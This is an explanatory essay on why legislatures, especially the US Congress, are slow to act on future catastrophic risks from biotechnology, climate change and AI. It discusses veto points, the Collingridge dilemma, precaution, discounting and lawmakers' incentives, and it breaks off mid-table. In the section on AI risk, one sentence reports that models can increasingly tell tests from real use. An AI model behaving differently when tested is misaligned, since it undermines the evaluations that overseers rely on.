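# Legislating for future catastrophic risks from biotechnology, climate change and AI: why legislatures struggle to act before harm appears

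## What it means to legislate before the harm

Future-risk legislation is law meant to prevent or reduce harms that lie wholly or mostly in the future. Examples include limits on greenhouse gas emissions, rules on laboratory work with dangerous pathogens, and requirements that companies test powerful AI models before release. A law of this kind can be needed long before any damage proves the need, and once the damage has occurred, it may be too late to prevent much of it.

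In *Legislating for the Future* (2025), the American legal scholars Gould and Van Loo argue that a statute passed today affects how severe later harms from biotechnology, climate change and AI turn out to be, but that the US Congress will tend to pass too few such statutes. They accept that Congress sometimes acts, and sometimes does too much, but think doing too little is the more likely error. The Cambridge risk researchers Recchia and Belfield make a similar complaint about national governments in general. They argue that any single catastrophe is unlikely, that there is often no precedent to learn from, and that many of the risks could take decades to arrive, which is longer than politicians usually plan for. They allow that defence ministries are often an exception.

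### Catastrophic risk, prevention and relief

A catastrophic risk is a possible event that would cause mass death or damage on a national or global scale. Writers set different thresholds. Boyd and Wilson (2021), in *Anticipatory Governance for Preventing and Mitigating Catastrophic and Existential Risks*, have in mind events that could kill a tenth or more of humanity or do trillions of dollars of damage. Covid-19 did that much damage but killed far less than a tenth of humanity. The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* defines a global catastrophic risk as one that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization" worldwide, and an existential risk as one that could cause human extinction.

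Those definitions come from the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, a modest piece of legislation on future risks. It requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to report to Congress on such threats within a year and every ten years after that, but it restricts nobody. RAND (2024), a research organisation, carried out the first assessment at the government's request, covering AI, asteroid and comet impacts, nuclear war, rapid climate change, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. Reporting every ten years is probably more suitable for supervolcanoes than for AI.

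Prevention means spending or rules that reduce a disaster beforehand, and relief means help given afterwards. The distinction depends on when the government acts, so a stockpile of masks bought before an emergency counts as prevention even though hospitals use it during one. In the financial crisis of 2008, Congress created a $700 billion programme to steady the banks. Gould and Van Loo class it as a response because it helped to stabilise the system but could not avert a crisis already under way. They add that it gave banks some reason to expect rescue the next time. They also note that spending can partly prevent other kinds of harm, since public investment in clean energy reduces emissions and spending on preparedness helps against pandemics. Keeping banks sound depends much more on binding rules, which are harder to pass than spending.

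### How a bill becomes law, and where it stops

A bill in the US Congress starts in either the House of Representatives or the Senate and usually goes first to a committee, whose chair decides whether to take it up. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), committees receive far more bills than they could examine in detail. If the chair takes up a bill, the committee may hold hearings, then debates amendments in a session called a markup and votes on whether to send the bill to the full chamber. Party leaders largely control which bills then reach the floor.

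In the House, a simple majority can then pass most bills. In the Senate, ending debate on ordinary legislation takes a cloture vote, which needs three-fifths of the senators, normally 60 of 100. The modern filibuster therefore lets 41 senators hold up a bill indefinitely without having to keep talking. For example, *Under pressure from President Trump, can the filibuster survive 2026?* (KIOS, 2026) reports that the SAVE America Act, a voter-identification bill, had passed the House but had not come to a vote in the Senate because it lacked Democratic support. Certain budget measures need only a simple majority, but the three-fifths threshold applies to most other laws, whichever party is in charge. From January 2027 the Democrats will hold 56 seats, their largest Senate majority since 2009, and they will still need Republican votes unless they change the rule. *Will Democrats Seek to Reform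 the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?* (Greene, 2026) reports that they disagree among themselves about changing it.

Both chambers must agree to an identical text before it goes to the president, who has ten days, Sundays excluded, to sign or veto it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Once the bill becomes law, opponents can still go to court, where judges may strike the statute down or narrow what an agency can do under it. Political scientists call a stage at which someone can stop a bill a veto point, and supporters have to get past every one of them.

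Few bills in Congress become law. The Congressional Record's *Interim Résumé of Congressional Activity* (2026) lists 69 public laws for 2025, against 10,488 bills and 235 joint resolutions introduced. The president vetoed two bills that year, and Congress overrode neither veto. For January to August 2026, the Congressional Record's *Résumé of Congressional Activity* (2026) lists another 34 laws, against 5,069 bills and 191 joint resolutions. The total is 103 laws against just under 16,000 measures, or about one in 155. This ratio somewhat overstates the difficulty, because members introduce many bills they don't expect to pass and leaders fold small bills into large ones. For example, the 2022 Act on catastrophic risk became law as one title of a very large defence statute.

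Parliamentary systems tend to have fewer veto points than the US system. In the United Kingdom, the government normally commands a majority in the elected House of Commons, and the House of Lords can delay most bills by about a year but cannot veto them. The Institute for Government's *The Parliament Acts* counts only seven general bills that became law over the Lords' objection. The number is small partly because the Lords gain little by resisting a chamber that can overrule them. As a rough test, if such parliaments act just as late on catastrophic risks as Congress does, the number of veto points cannot be the main cause of the delay.

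Delegation is a legislature's grant of rule-making or enforcement power to an agency. It matters for future risks because an agency can revise a rule as a technology changes without sending a new bill past every veto point, though it can also fail to use its powers. American courts allow delegation within limits. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, the Supreme Court asked whether Congress had supplied an "intelligible principle", which requires Congress to make clear both the general policy and the boundaries of the agency's authority. The Court upheld the delegation, which concerned a fund for communications services, by six votes to three in June 2025 (Ballotpedia, *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research*).

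Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. Congress can set a minimum that states may exceed, or it can set a single national standard and forbid states to add to it. A single standard spares companies from having to follow fifty different sets of rules. But if that standard is weak, or if Congress blocks state rules without replacing them, people may have less protection than before Congress acted.

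### How the harm arrives

Climate damage accumulates as each year's emissions add to the greenhouse gas already in the atmosphere. Some of the warming is visible now, though the worst of it lies decades ahead. A legislature therefore has measurements to go on, and the harm from delay grows gradually. People disagree about how far climate change counts as catastrophic. According to a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, RAND's assessment describes climate risks that are local and regional, and does not identify climate change as an existential risk. However, damage on a national scale is enough to make a risk catastrophic. Slow change can also turn abrupt, and Boyd and Wilson include unexpected climate feedback loops among the disasters that could come sooner than people expect.

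An engineered pandemic would be rare and sudden. A pathogen altered to spread or kill more efficiently could travel from one laboratory, or one attacker, to most of the world in months, and there would be no casualties to count before its release. A year without such a pandemic therefore looks the same whether the rules on laboratories are good, bad or missing. Even a clear warning does not guarantee action. After the SARS outbreak of the early 2000s, experts described coronavirus pandemics as a time bomb, and Boyd and Wilson call Covid-19 a "black elephant", a disaster that specialists widely predicted and governments ignored.

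The size of the risk from AI depends on what the systems can do, which changes from year to year. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, noted that the programming tasks AI agents could reliably complete had grown within a year from those that take a person under ten minutes to those that take about half an hour; later models have gone far beyond that. The harm done by last year's models is therefore a poor guide to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Testing before release is of limited help because models can increasingly distinguish a test from real use. Some harms, such as fraud with AI-generated content, are already well documented, while others remain uncertain and could be severe.

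Experts also disagree about how an AI catastrophe would unfold. Benjamin Boudreaux, a panellist in RAND's *Is AI an Existential Risk?* (2024), worried less about a sudden event than about incremental harms that worsen over time, as with climate change. If he is right, the early damage may give legislators some warning, which they might not get if a single misuse of AI led to an engineered pandemic.

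Bengio and colleagues call the resulting choice an "evidence dilemma", in which a government that acts early may lock in measures that do not work, but one that waits for conclusive data may leave society exposed. The idea predates modern AI. A version of it is known in the study of technology as the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that a technology is easy to control before its effects are known and hard to control afterward.

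The worst events in these three domains have not happened, so researchers look for a comparison with a longer record. Gould and Van Loo choose financial crises, which have recurred for centuries and which historians have documented closely. The danger of a financial crisis is always present but only sometimes materialises, unlike the harm from car accidents or water pollution, which occurs every year. Financial crises also come from private firms whose ordinary business is useful, so a regulator has to limit the risk while keeping the benefit, much as with energy companies or AI developers.

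Financial crises recur, so a legislature can learn from the last one and prepare for the next, but an existential catastrophe would leave nobody able to recover and legislate better. Lessons from finance about lawmakers' incentives probably apply to other catastrophic risks more easily than lessons about learning from disaster.

### Four uncertainties

Anyone who proposes a rule against a future harm has to argue for it under several kinds of uncertainty at once, and Gould and Van Loo distinguish four.

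The first concerns probability. In 2025 several AI companies tested new models before release and could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. According to Bengio and colleagues, the companies released the models with extra safeguards. The tests did not give legislators an estimate of how likely such an attack was.

Another factor is magnitude, or how bad the event would be if it happened. Recchia and Belfield write that a pandemic could threaten hundreds of millions of people, and potentially billions. The ends of that range differ by a factor of about ten and might justify quite different sacrifices.

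A third uncertainty is whether the policy would work. New Zealand's pandemic plan before Covid-19 was for influenza. Boyd and Wilson point out that decision makers had not contemplated closing the border or managing quarantine, the measures that proved most effective.

Finally, a rule that lowers one risk may raise another. Geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, might offset some warming, but Boyd and Wilson list it as a global catastrophic risk itself.

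A little notation shows how the four fit together. Let *p* be the chance of the disaster over some period and *D* the damage it would do, and let *p′* and *D′* be the same quantities with the rule in force. Let *C* be the cost of complying with the rule and *S* the expected damage from any new risks it creates. Then

expected net benefit = *pD* − *p′D′* − *C* − *S*.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a disaster has a 1% chance of happening in the next decade and would cost $1 trillion, and that a rule would halve the chance. The rule then saves $5 billion in expectation, and is worth having if it costs $2 billion and creates no new risk. If the true chance is 0.1%, the expected saving falls to $500 million and the rule costs more than it saves. Experience will not easily settle which figure is right, because fifty years without a disaster would be about 95% likely if the chance were 1%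 a decade and 99.5% likely if it were 0.1%. Fifty quiet years are therefore very weak evidence against the rule, though its opponents can still cite them.

Gould and Van Loo say that these uncertainties are absent, or much smaller, when the harm is already present. That seems right for the first two but less clearly right for the third, since governments often do not know whether a policy against a present harm will work either. They do get feedback, however. If a road-safety law fails, the legislature can see this in the next year's deaths and try something else.

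### What would show that legislatures act late

A legislature that waits is not necessarily late, because it may sensibly be waiting for information. To show that it was late, one needs evidence that people knew enough earlier to justify a rule, that a workable rule was available, and that passing it then would have reduced the harm. No single kind of evidence covers all three points.

Theoretical arguments and formal models can show that delay follows from certain assumptions, such as that lawmakers care mainly about the next election, but not how often those assumptions hold. Election returns provide direct evidence on this, because they record how voters treated politicians who had spent money on prevention or relief. Most of this evidence, though, concerns floods, storms and similar events, which are smaller and more familiar than an unprecedented catastrophe. With surveys and experiments,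 researchers can ask about unfamiliar threats and vary one factor at a time, but they have to rely on what people say or do when little is at stake.

Dated records of legislation can show whether laws cluster after disasters. Even in finance, the pattern is uneven. Gould and Van Loo cite one count that found it fits securities laws better than banking laws. A cluster would not prove that the earlier inaction was a mistake, and the records omit threats that produced neither a disaster nor a bill. Case histories can show who blocked a proposal and what they knew at the time, but they suffer from selection bias because researchers tend to study episodes that became famous.

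Studies of what early rules achieved come closest to showing how much harm delay does, but they also require the hardest comparison, with a world in which the rule passed later or never. Researchers can attempt that comparison with some confidence for emissions, which governments estimate every year, but mostly cannot for a pandemic that did not happen.

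## The argument that control comes too early or too late

David Collingridge, of the Technology Policy Unit at the University of Aston in Birmingham, set out what is now called the Collingridge dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that people can avoid a technology's bad effects only if they know what those effects are or will be and can still change the technology. He thought these two conditions seldom held at the same time. Later writers call the lack of early knowledge the information problem and the difficulty of late change the power problem.

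Collingridge's main example was the motor car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the smog, the leaded petrol or the dependence on oil. By the time he wrote, the damage was obvious and change had become slow and expensive.

Between these two stages, a technology becomes entrenched. In Collingridge's account, technologies come to depend on one another, so that changing one means changing many. *Locked into the car* (2018), an Australian case study by ACOLA, lists the roads, car parks and repair facilities that grew up around the car and locked it in. People also choose homes and jobs assuming they will drive. Companies and workers then acquire an interest in keeping things as they are, and they defend it in politics.

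A technology can also become entrenched without lobbyists. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* describes what Collingridge called the "hedging circle" in energy planning. Planners fear a shortage more than a surplus, so they forecast high growth in demand and build large power stations to meet it. Consumers respond to the plentiful supply by using more energy, so the forecast looks correct and the planners build again. Smaller plants or better insulation seem risky throughout, even if they would have been cheaper.

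### Decisions that are cheap to correct

Most people had tried to escape the dilemma by predicting better. Collingridge thought this was hopeless for a new technology, because decision makers cannot even list the possible outcomes, let alone assign probabilities to them. He followed the philosopher Karl Popper in treating error as unavoidable, and concluded that people should prefer decisions whose errors they can find early and correct cheaply.

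Collingridge defined the control cost of a decision as the cost of applying a remedy if the decision turns out to be wrong. When nobody knows that cost in advance, he advised choosing options with low fixed costs, because less money is lost if they fail. According to Genus and Stirling, he treated long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure as warning signs, and applied them to nuclear power, high-rise housing, irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle. Small and varied systems are more flexible, but they give up economies of scale.

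Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, objects that nobody can tell early on how much to spend on keeping a technology flexible. If people in 1908 could not foresee air pollution from cars, they could not have estimated the cost of monitoring it either. The mistakes might also turn out to be trivial, in which case the money spent on preparing to correct them is wasted. The objection seems right about how much to spend, but weaker against comparing options by their flexibility. A planner can know that ten small plants will be easier to replace than one enormous one without foreseeing any particular accident. Croy makes a more modest proposal than Collingridge, that when several versions of a technology are under development, at least some of them should be easy to correct.

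The remedy suggests that a legislature could regulate a technology without banning it. A law might require companies to report accidents, keep records or make products that they can recall, so that a stricter rule would be easier to impose later.

### A worked example

Collingridge would have disliked what follows, since it assigns probabilities to things he thought unknowable. But it makes clear what his remedy depends on.

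Suppose that a new technology has a 0.1 probability of being dangerous, and that if it is dangerous and nobody controls it, it will do 1,000 units of harm. Controlling it now costs 40 units whether or not it is dangerous, and prevents 90% of the harm. The expected loss from controlling it now is 40 + 0.1 × 100 = 50 units.

The alternative is to wait until it is known whether the technology is dangerous. If it is safe, waiting causes no loss. If it is dangerous, entrenchment has raised the cost of control to 200, and control prevents only half the harm, leaving 500. With a 0.1 probability of danger, the expected loss from waiting is 0.1 × (200 + 500) = 70, and control now is the better choice.

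If *p* is the probability of danger, the expected loss is 40 + 100*p* with control now and 700*p* with waiting. The two are equal when *p* is 1 in 15, or about 6.7%. The legislature should therefore act now whenever *p* is above that figure, even if the technology is very probably safe.

A third option is to add a reporting rule that costs 10 and keeps late control cheap. If the technology proves dangerous, control then costs 60 and prevents 80% of the harm. The expected loss falls to 10 + 0.1 × (60 + 200) = 36, which is lower than under either of the other options.

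| Option | Loss if safe | Loss if dangerous | Expected loss at *p* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control now | 40 | 140 | 50 |
| Wait, with costly late control | 0 | 700 | 70 |
| Reporting rule, then cheap late control | 10 | 270 | 36 |
| Wait, with late control cheap anyway | 0 | 260 | 26 |

On these figures, the reporting rule is the best choice if the probability of danger is between about 2.3% and 18.75%. Waiting is better below that range, and controlling the technology at once is better above it.

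The ranking changes in the last row of the table, where late control would have stayed cheap without any rule. Waiting is then the best option, with a loss of 26, while the reporting rule wastes 10 and immediate control is the worst option. The probability above which immediate control beats waiting rises from 1 in 15 to 1 in 4. Two people who agree on how dangerous a technology is can therefore disagree about legislating, because only one of them expects entrenchment. Someone unsure about entrenchment should still prefer the reporting rule unless they are more than about 77% confident that late control would stay cheap without it.

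The example favors waiting by assuming that the legislature will act once it knows the truth, which lawmakers facing an election may not do. It also favors the reporting rule by stipulating that 10 units of paperwork will save so much later. If nobody read the reports, the rule would lose 80, more than any other option.

### Discounting later losses

In the figures above, a loss in fifty years counts as much as a loss today. Economists usually give the later loss less weight, which is called discounting. At a yearly rate *r*, a loss *L* that arrives after *t* years has a present value of *L* / (1 + *r*)^*t*.

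A loss of $1,000 billion in 50 years is worth about $34 billion today at a discount rate of 7%, and about $372 billion at 2%. If the loss has a one-in-ten chance of happening, those figures fall to $3.4 billion and $37 billion. A rule that costs $10 billion now and removes the risk would fail a cost-benefit test at the higher rate and easily pass at the lower one, even though the science and the rule are the same in both cases.

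The usual defence of a high discount rate is that the money could be invested instead. At 7%, $34 billion would grow to $1,000 billion in fifty years, which could compensate the victims in full. This argument works better for ordinary losses than for catastrophes. A national or global disaster could destroy the investments, and money does not compensate the dead. There is also no guarantee that anyone will set the fund aside. However, a rate close to zero would let speculative harms to very distant generations outweigh almost any present need.

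Discounting matters much less when the harm may come soon. A $1 trillion loss five years from now is worth $713 billion today at a discount rate of 7% and $906 billion at 2%. The choice of rate can decide an argument about climate policy, because much of the damage lies decades away, but it should seldom decide one about a pathogen that somebody could release within a few years.

### Harm that nobody can undo

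Waiting is valuable because people can act on what they learn, but if the harm is irreversible, the information may come too late to be useful.

Lead in petrol raised this problem while Collingridge was developing his ideas. In *An Analysis of Some Control Strategies for Environmental Lead*, his doctoral student McEvoy (1979) studied ways to reduce the lead in car exhaust, the source of more than 90% of airborne lead. Some studies had linked low exposures to lower intelligence and behavioural problems in children, but McEvoy regarded most of the evidence as barely circumstantial. Removing the lead would waste a great deal of money if it was harmless, but waiting for proof might leave children with permanent damage if it was not.

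McEvoy could estimate what each method of control would cost but not what it would be worth. He therefore calculated each method's cost per unit reduction in blood lead, and suggested treating the cost of a cheap method as an insurance premium. If even the best method was expensive, the government might reasonably accept the risk and spend the money on something else, such as cancer research.

If the harm in the worked example is irreversible, late control prevents nothing. The expected loss from waiting rises to 100, and immediate control becomes worthwhile at a probability of about 4.4% instead of 6.7%. The reporting rule becomes useless, since it costs 10 and the harm happens anyway. This seriously limits Collingridge's remedy. Monitoring suits a pollutant that accumulates slowly better than a pathogen that could spread around the world before anyone reads the first report.

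Rules can be hard to reverse too. A law may close a factory or disperse a research team, and repealing it will not bring them back. The veto points that make a statute hard to pass also make it hard to repeal. Legislators therefore have a reason to make early rules easy to revise or set them to expire. An unnecessary rule is still a less serious error than a failure to prevent a catastrophe, because a country can usually recover from the rule, though with some losses, and may not recover from the catastrophe.

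### Precaution and its victims

The precautionary principle turns this concern into a general policy, although people use the name for different things. The Rio Declaration of 1992, an agreement among governments on environment and development, says that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This mild version leaves plenty of room for weighing costs. A stronger version would keep an innovation off the market until its developers prove it will do no harm. In *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018), Thierer attributes the strong version to many scholars of technology, who he thinks prefer to call it "anticipatory governance".

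The strong version of precaution can itself cause deaths. If regulators delay a useful medicine, some patients will die who would have lived, and it is hard to identify them afterwards. Precaution can also kill more directly. Parson notes in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that after the 2011 reactor failures at Fukushima, the projected deaths from radiation among the public rounded to zero, while the evacuation led to roughly fifty deaths among sick and elderly people. The evacuation also helped keep radiation exposures low, so these deaths do not make it a mistake.

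The choice between coal and nuclear power is a larger example. Parson cites estimates that pollution from coal-fired power stations caused 13,200 deaths in the United States in 2010 alone, and that the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 will eventually cause about 4,000 cancer deaths. A country that blocks nuclear power as a precaution and burns coal instead may kill more people than it saves. This argument does not apply to strict safety rules for reactors, since Parson credits redundant safety systems with much of the industry's good record.

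The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a principle forbidding every serious risk forbids every option, including regulation, because there are risks in both acting and not acting. In his view, people think such a principle gives clear advice only because they notice some dangers and overlook others. He proposed a narrower anti-catastrophe principle, which would let governments act without waiting for proof when the worst outcomes are catastrophic and nobody can assign them probabilities. Officials should then lean towards the option whose worst outcome is least bad, while taking account of the precaution's drawbacks and any catastrophe it might cause.

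The table shows how Sunstein's principle differs from minimising the expected loss. The worst-case loss is 140 for control now, 270 for the reporting rule and 700 for waiting with costly late control. If nobody could say whether the probability of danger was 0.1 or 0.001, Sunstein's principle would favour control now, even though the reporting rule has the lowest expected loss when the probability is 0.1. If control now could lead to a loss of 1,000, say by preventing the development of a vaccine, it would no longer have the smallest worst-case loss.

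Sunstein's principle still requires somebody to decide which worst cases to take seriously. With enough imagination, people can describe a catastrophe that almost any technology might cause, or one that it might prevent. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) accepts that new rules for new technology are sometimes sensible but argues that the urge to legislate more often goes beyond what the reasons for it support. The principle is most useful when experts can explain how the catastrophe would happen, even if they cannot say how likely it is.

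### A law or a tendency

People have clearly controlled some dangerous technologies well, although a strict reading of the dilemma implies that nobody ever does. Collingridge's own remedy would make no sense if that reading were correct. Parson notes that Collingridge relied mainly on cases from the 1960s and 1970s, chiefly nuclear power and the major sources of air and water pollution, and on the longer history of the car. Industrial democracies have since managed such risks much better than a strict reading would predict.

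Parson explains the successes by separating what people know from what they can control. A new technology often does harm in a familiar way. A factory may make a new product, but if it burns fuel or discharges a known chemical, regulators already understand the danger. Civil aviation and nuclear power are harder to analyse, but fairly few organisations run them, those organisations are competent, and almost everyone agrees that they need strict control. Governments also have unusual power over risky scientific research because they fund so much of it.

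He finds the worst difficulties where scientists discover a new way that something already in wide use can do harm, as happened with the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. He also finds risks hard to manage when they depend on how people choose to use a technology, or when they come from loosely defined fields, in which he includes synthetic biology and AI. So the dilemma seems to be a tendency that is stronger for some technologies than for others. This makes it more useful to a legislator, who can check which features a particular technology has.

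Even the car only partly fits the strict version of the argument. Parson notes that countries put millions of dirty cars on the road before they started cleaning them up. Regulation did later reduce the pollution, but he counts this as a success only if the environment can withstand the delay. It also helped that engineers could change the engine and the fuel without replacing the car. Exhaust pollution proved easier to reduce than dependence on driving, and that dependence is closer to what Collingridge meant by entrenchment.

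Hindsight creates another difficulty, because knowing which consequences of the car mattered makes it easy to say that nobody in 1908 foresaw them. At least one person did foresee the harm from leaded petrol. The European Environment Agency's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* reports that in the 1920s, before the fuel was entrenched, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson told a conference that lead was as serious a menace to public health as infectious disease, and that the harm would come on gradually. Treating his warning as proof would be another kind of hindsight, since people also give early warnings about technologies that turn out to be harmless, but the delay in controlling leaded petrol cannot be put down to ignorance alone.

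The later history of lead suggests that the two halves of the dilemma are connected, because those with a stake in a technology can slow or dispute the gathering of information about it as it spreads. Robert Kehoe dominated research on environmental lead from the 1930s, and his findings set the accepted threshold for safe exposure, which was wrong. Genus and Stirling report that Collingridge used the case to show how a few experts can control what a field believes. When Herbert Needleman published evidence in 1979 that children with more lead in their teeth had lower IQs, the lead industry's trade association asked Congress to abandon or delay planned legislation, as Sutton recounts in a history of the fuel for *Chemistry World*.

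Regulators still removed lead from petrol. Kerr and Newell's *Policy-Induced Technology Adoption* follows American refineries from 1971 to 1995, as the government drastically reduced the lead it allowed in petrol. Late control was possible, but it came half a century after Henderson's warning and too late to protect the children already exposed.

In *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, Liebert and Schmidt (2010) question the dilemma's assumptions about time, knowledge and power. They point out that Collingridge never said exactly what counts as "early" or "late". This makes the dilemma hard to test, since a supporter can always say that a successful rule came at a lucky moment in between. They also think he pictured control as something that politicians do to a technology from outside. Much modern science has practical aims from the start, so researchers and funders can discuss those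 aims long before there is a product to regulate. Such discussion helps more with intended uses than with accidents or unintended uses. Liebert and Schmidt add that Collingridge's remedy, applied strictly, might stop people from developing new technologies.

Genus and Stirling see a tension between Collingridge's preference for small, reversible steps and the large, rapid changes that climate change seems to require. They suggest that many small steps may sometimes add up to a transformation, but concede that the tension remains. A country that needs to replace most of its power stations within a few decades cannot avoid large commitments, some of which will probably be mistakes. Genus and Stirling also note that Collingridge gave little guidance on how people affected by a technology could gain a real say over it.

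Thierer treats the dilemma as a version of the "pacing problem", the idea that technology changes faster than law can. He borrows the standard formulation from the writer Larry Downes, who held that technology changes exponentially while social, economic and legal systems change incrementally. But the pacing problem concerns speed, and a legislature could in principle solve it by working faster. Collingridge's dilemma would remain, because even a fast legislature would not know early on what to prohibit.

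Thierer also thinks the dilemma implies that technologies should be controlled while they are young. Many people who use it read it that way, but Collingridge recommended keeping decisions correctable and did not ask innovators to prove their products safe. Thierer is more convincing when he complains that advocates of early control seldom say in detail what they would do. He expects societies to adapt and "muddle through", as they have before. They did so with cars, and eventually with lead, but this record consists of mistakes that people survived, so it is much less reassuring about a technology whose first serious failure could be a catastrophe.

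## Models of elected lawmakers: who pays, who gains and who can block

Yandell Henderson's early warning about leaded petrol shows that legislatures can fail to act even when someone has correctly described the danger. Political scientists explain such failures by looking at lawmakers' incentives, and usually assume that members want, above all, to keep their seats. David Mayhew built *Congress: The Electoral Connection* (1974) on this assumption, partly because a member who loses an election can achieve nothing else in Congress. The assumption is a simplification, but it largely explains why a lawmaker might understand a future risk and still neglect it.

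### Who pays and who gains

Suppose a safety rule would cost ten companies $100 million each, or $1 billion in total, and save the public $6.8 billion in expected damage. Each company has good reason to hire lobbyists. The public's gain is $20 per person when spread over 340 million people, which is hardly enough to justify spending an afternoon writing to a member of Congress.

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why the larger group tends to lose such contests. Everyone enjoys the extra safety whether or not they campaigned for it, so each person does best to leave the campaigning to others. Each company would also rather leave the lobbying to others, but with $100 million at stake, one may find it worthwhile to lobby even if the other nine contribute nothing.

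In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits are concentrated or widely spread. He called the politics of concentrated costs and widely spread benefits "entrepreneurial", because such a law usually needs a skilled advocate who can rouse the public, often helped by a scandal or crisis. These laws do pass, which Wilson thought might seem astonishing. His examples included the American car-safety and clean-air laws of the 1960s and 1970s.

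A lawmaker could still act for the public if doing so won votes. Mayhew observed that members spend much of their time on credit claiming, which means persuading constituents that they personally achieved something good. They can easily claim credit for a new bridge, but hardly at all for a slightly lower chance of a pandemic. Mayhew also noted that members gain from taking popular positions, whatever happens afterwards. A senator can therefore benefit from a speech about catastrophic risk without doing the slow work of passing a bill.

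R. Douglas Arnold added the idea of traceability in *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990). Voters can reward or punish a member for an outcome only if they notice the outcome, connect it to something the government did, and see that the member contributed. If a pandemic never happens, voters have nothing to notice, but the burdens of preventing it are much easier to trace. A laboratory director who has to close a research programme knows which law required the closure and can look up who voted for that law.

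Arnold described how leaders can help a legislature act by reducing traceability, which means hiding their members' part in an unpopular decision, for example by leaving the painful details to an agency. He also thought members pay attention to issues the public might come to care about, as well as those it already cares about. An energetic advocate can therefore sometimes win votes for a measure that few people are following.

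### Six obstacles in Congress

Gould and Van Loo combine these ideas with the way Congress works to identify six obstacles to legislating on future risks. Their evidence comes mainly from finance, so each obstacle needs to be checked against evidence from climate change and biotechnology.

The costs of financial safety rules fall mostly on large banks, which have the money to resist them. Gould and Van Loo cite research by Igan and Mishra, which found that lobbying by financial firms was associated with how legislators voted. This does not prove that lobbying changes votes, since firms may spend money on legislators who already agree with them. Concentrated costs are also an obstacle to climate policy, because coal, oil and gas companies would lose so much business. A carbon tax also raises household bills, so its opponents can appeal to a large part of the public. In biotechnology, the costs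 fall on laboratories, their funders and companies that make DNA to order. They probably have less money for lobbying than oil companies, but scientists can credibly warn that a rule will delay new medicines. Some companies, however, support rules that will hurt their competitors more than themselves.

Benefits that are diffuse, late and hard to trace are an obstacle in both fields. When a ban removes lead pipes, people's health improves, but nobody can prove how much the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American banking law passed after the 2008 crisis, has reduced the chance of another crisis. With climate change, the main trouble is that many of the people who will benefit cannot vote because they live abroad or are not yet born. A biosecurity rule might prevent an attack as soon as next year, but nobody would know that it had.

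The Senate's three-fifths threshold is the main procedural obstacle to almost any bill that imposes new duties. Party leaders also prefer not to raise subjects that divide their own members. Banking rules divide the Democrats, the party more likely to propose them. Climate policy has divided them less, and Gould and Van Loo list it among the subjects on which the party legislated early in the Biden administration. Biotechnology is harder to classify because neither party has made it a central issue. Leaders have no major dispute to avoid, but they also have little to gain by giving it floor time.

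Veto points also make strict statutes hard to repeal, so procedure alone does not favour weak regulation. Veto points lead to too little regulation mainly when a risk is new, because existing law then covers it barely or not at all.

Complexity makes it hard to legislate on both climate change and biotechnology, though probably harder on biotechnology. Members of Congress spend much of their time raising money and campaigning, and nearly all are generalists. They depend on their staff, but Congress has cut staffing since 1980, and aides leave sooner. Many young aides have never worked through a financial crisis, and some cannot remember the last one. Congress therefore gets much of its expertise from the industries it regulates, which know a great deal but have reasons to present it selectively. Legislators working on climate change can at least consult the international scientific assessments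 published regularly since 1990. The laboratories that a biotechnology law would restrict hold much of the knowledge about dangerous pathogens, and some of it is too hazardous to publish.

Spending reverses the usual politics of regulation, because the recipients know who they are and the cost is spread over all taxpayers. Gould and Van Loo therefore list the difficulty of substituting money for rules as an obstacle in finance. This obstacle is much smaller in climate policy, where subsidies can achieve some of what rules would. Biotechnology falls in between, because spending on vaccines and masks limits the damage from an outbreak but does not stop anyone from making a dangerous pathogen.

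Even a law that passes may weaken later. A later Congress may repeal part of it, as happened to some of the 2010 banking rules. An agency may not use its powers, or may come to see things as the industry it regulates does. Judges may narrow the law, and several recent Supreme Court decisions have made it harder for agencies to act. A law may also become less effective because circumstances change while its text does not, which political scientists call policy drift. For example, lending may move from banks to firms that banking law does not cover.

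Climate rules are especially vulnerable to court challenges and changes of government because they require large investments over many years. Drift is probably the greater danger in biotechnology, because a statute that lists dangerous pathogens by name will cover less of the risk as people learn to make new ones.

The six obstacles overlap, so they should not count as six separate pieces of evidence. An industry facing high costs will lobby at each veto point, supply the technical advice and later press for repeal. If the industry is weak or divided, several obstacles may shrink at once.

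### Why rational voters might punish prevention

In the models discussed so far, voters have mostly been inattentive. *Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) shows that better-informed voters might not solve the problem. In its formal model of elections, voters are fully rational and know that incumbents spend less on disaster prevention than would be good for voters. They still re-elect incumbents at very high rates, and would punish one who spent more.

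In the model, the players are voters and politicians, and voters cannot observe why a politician wants office. Some politicians care about the public, while others may see a prevention budget as a source of money for themselves or their friends. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, group the model with other explanations based on distrust, in which voters expect the government to spend prevention money corruptly or inefficiently.

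For example, suppose 1,000 towns each have a mayor who can start a flood-prevention programme costing $10 million. An honest mayor's programme would prevent $30 million of expected damage. A self-serving mayor would steal half the money, and the rest would prevent only $15 million of damage. Residents would still be better off with the programme, by $20 million under an honest mayor and $5 million under a self-serving one.

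Residents can see how much the mayor spends but not where the money goes. They know that 600 mayors are honest and 400 are self-serving, and that a challenger also has a 60% chance of being honest. Suppose 5% of honest mayors and 20% of self-serving mayors start the programme. The self-serving ones are more tempted because they can take some of the money. The mayors then divide as follows.

| | Honest | Self-serving | Share honest |
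|---|---|---|---|
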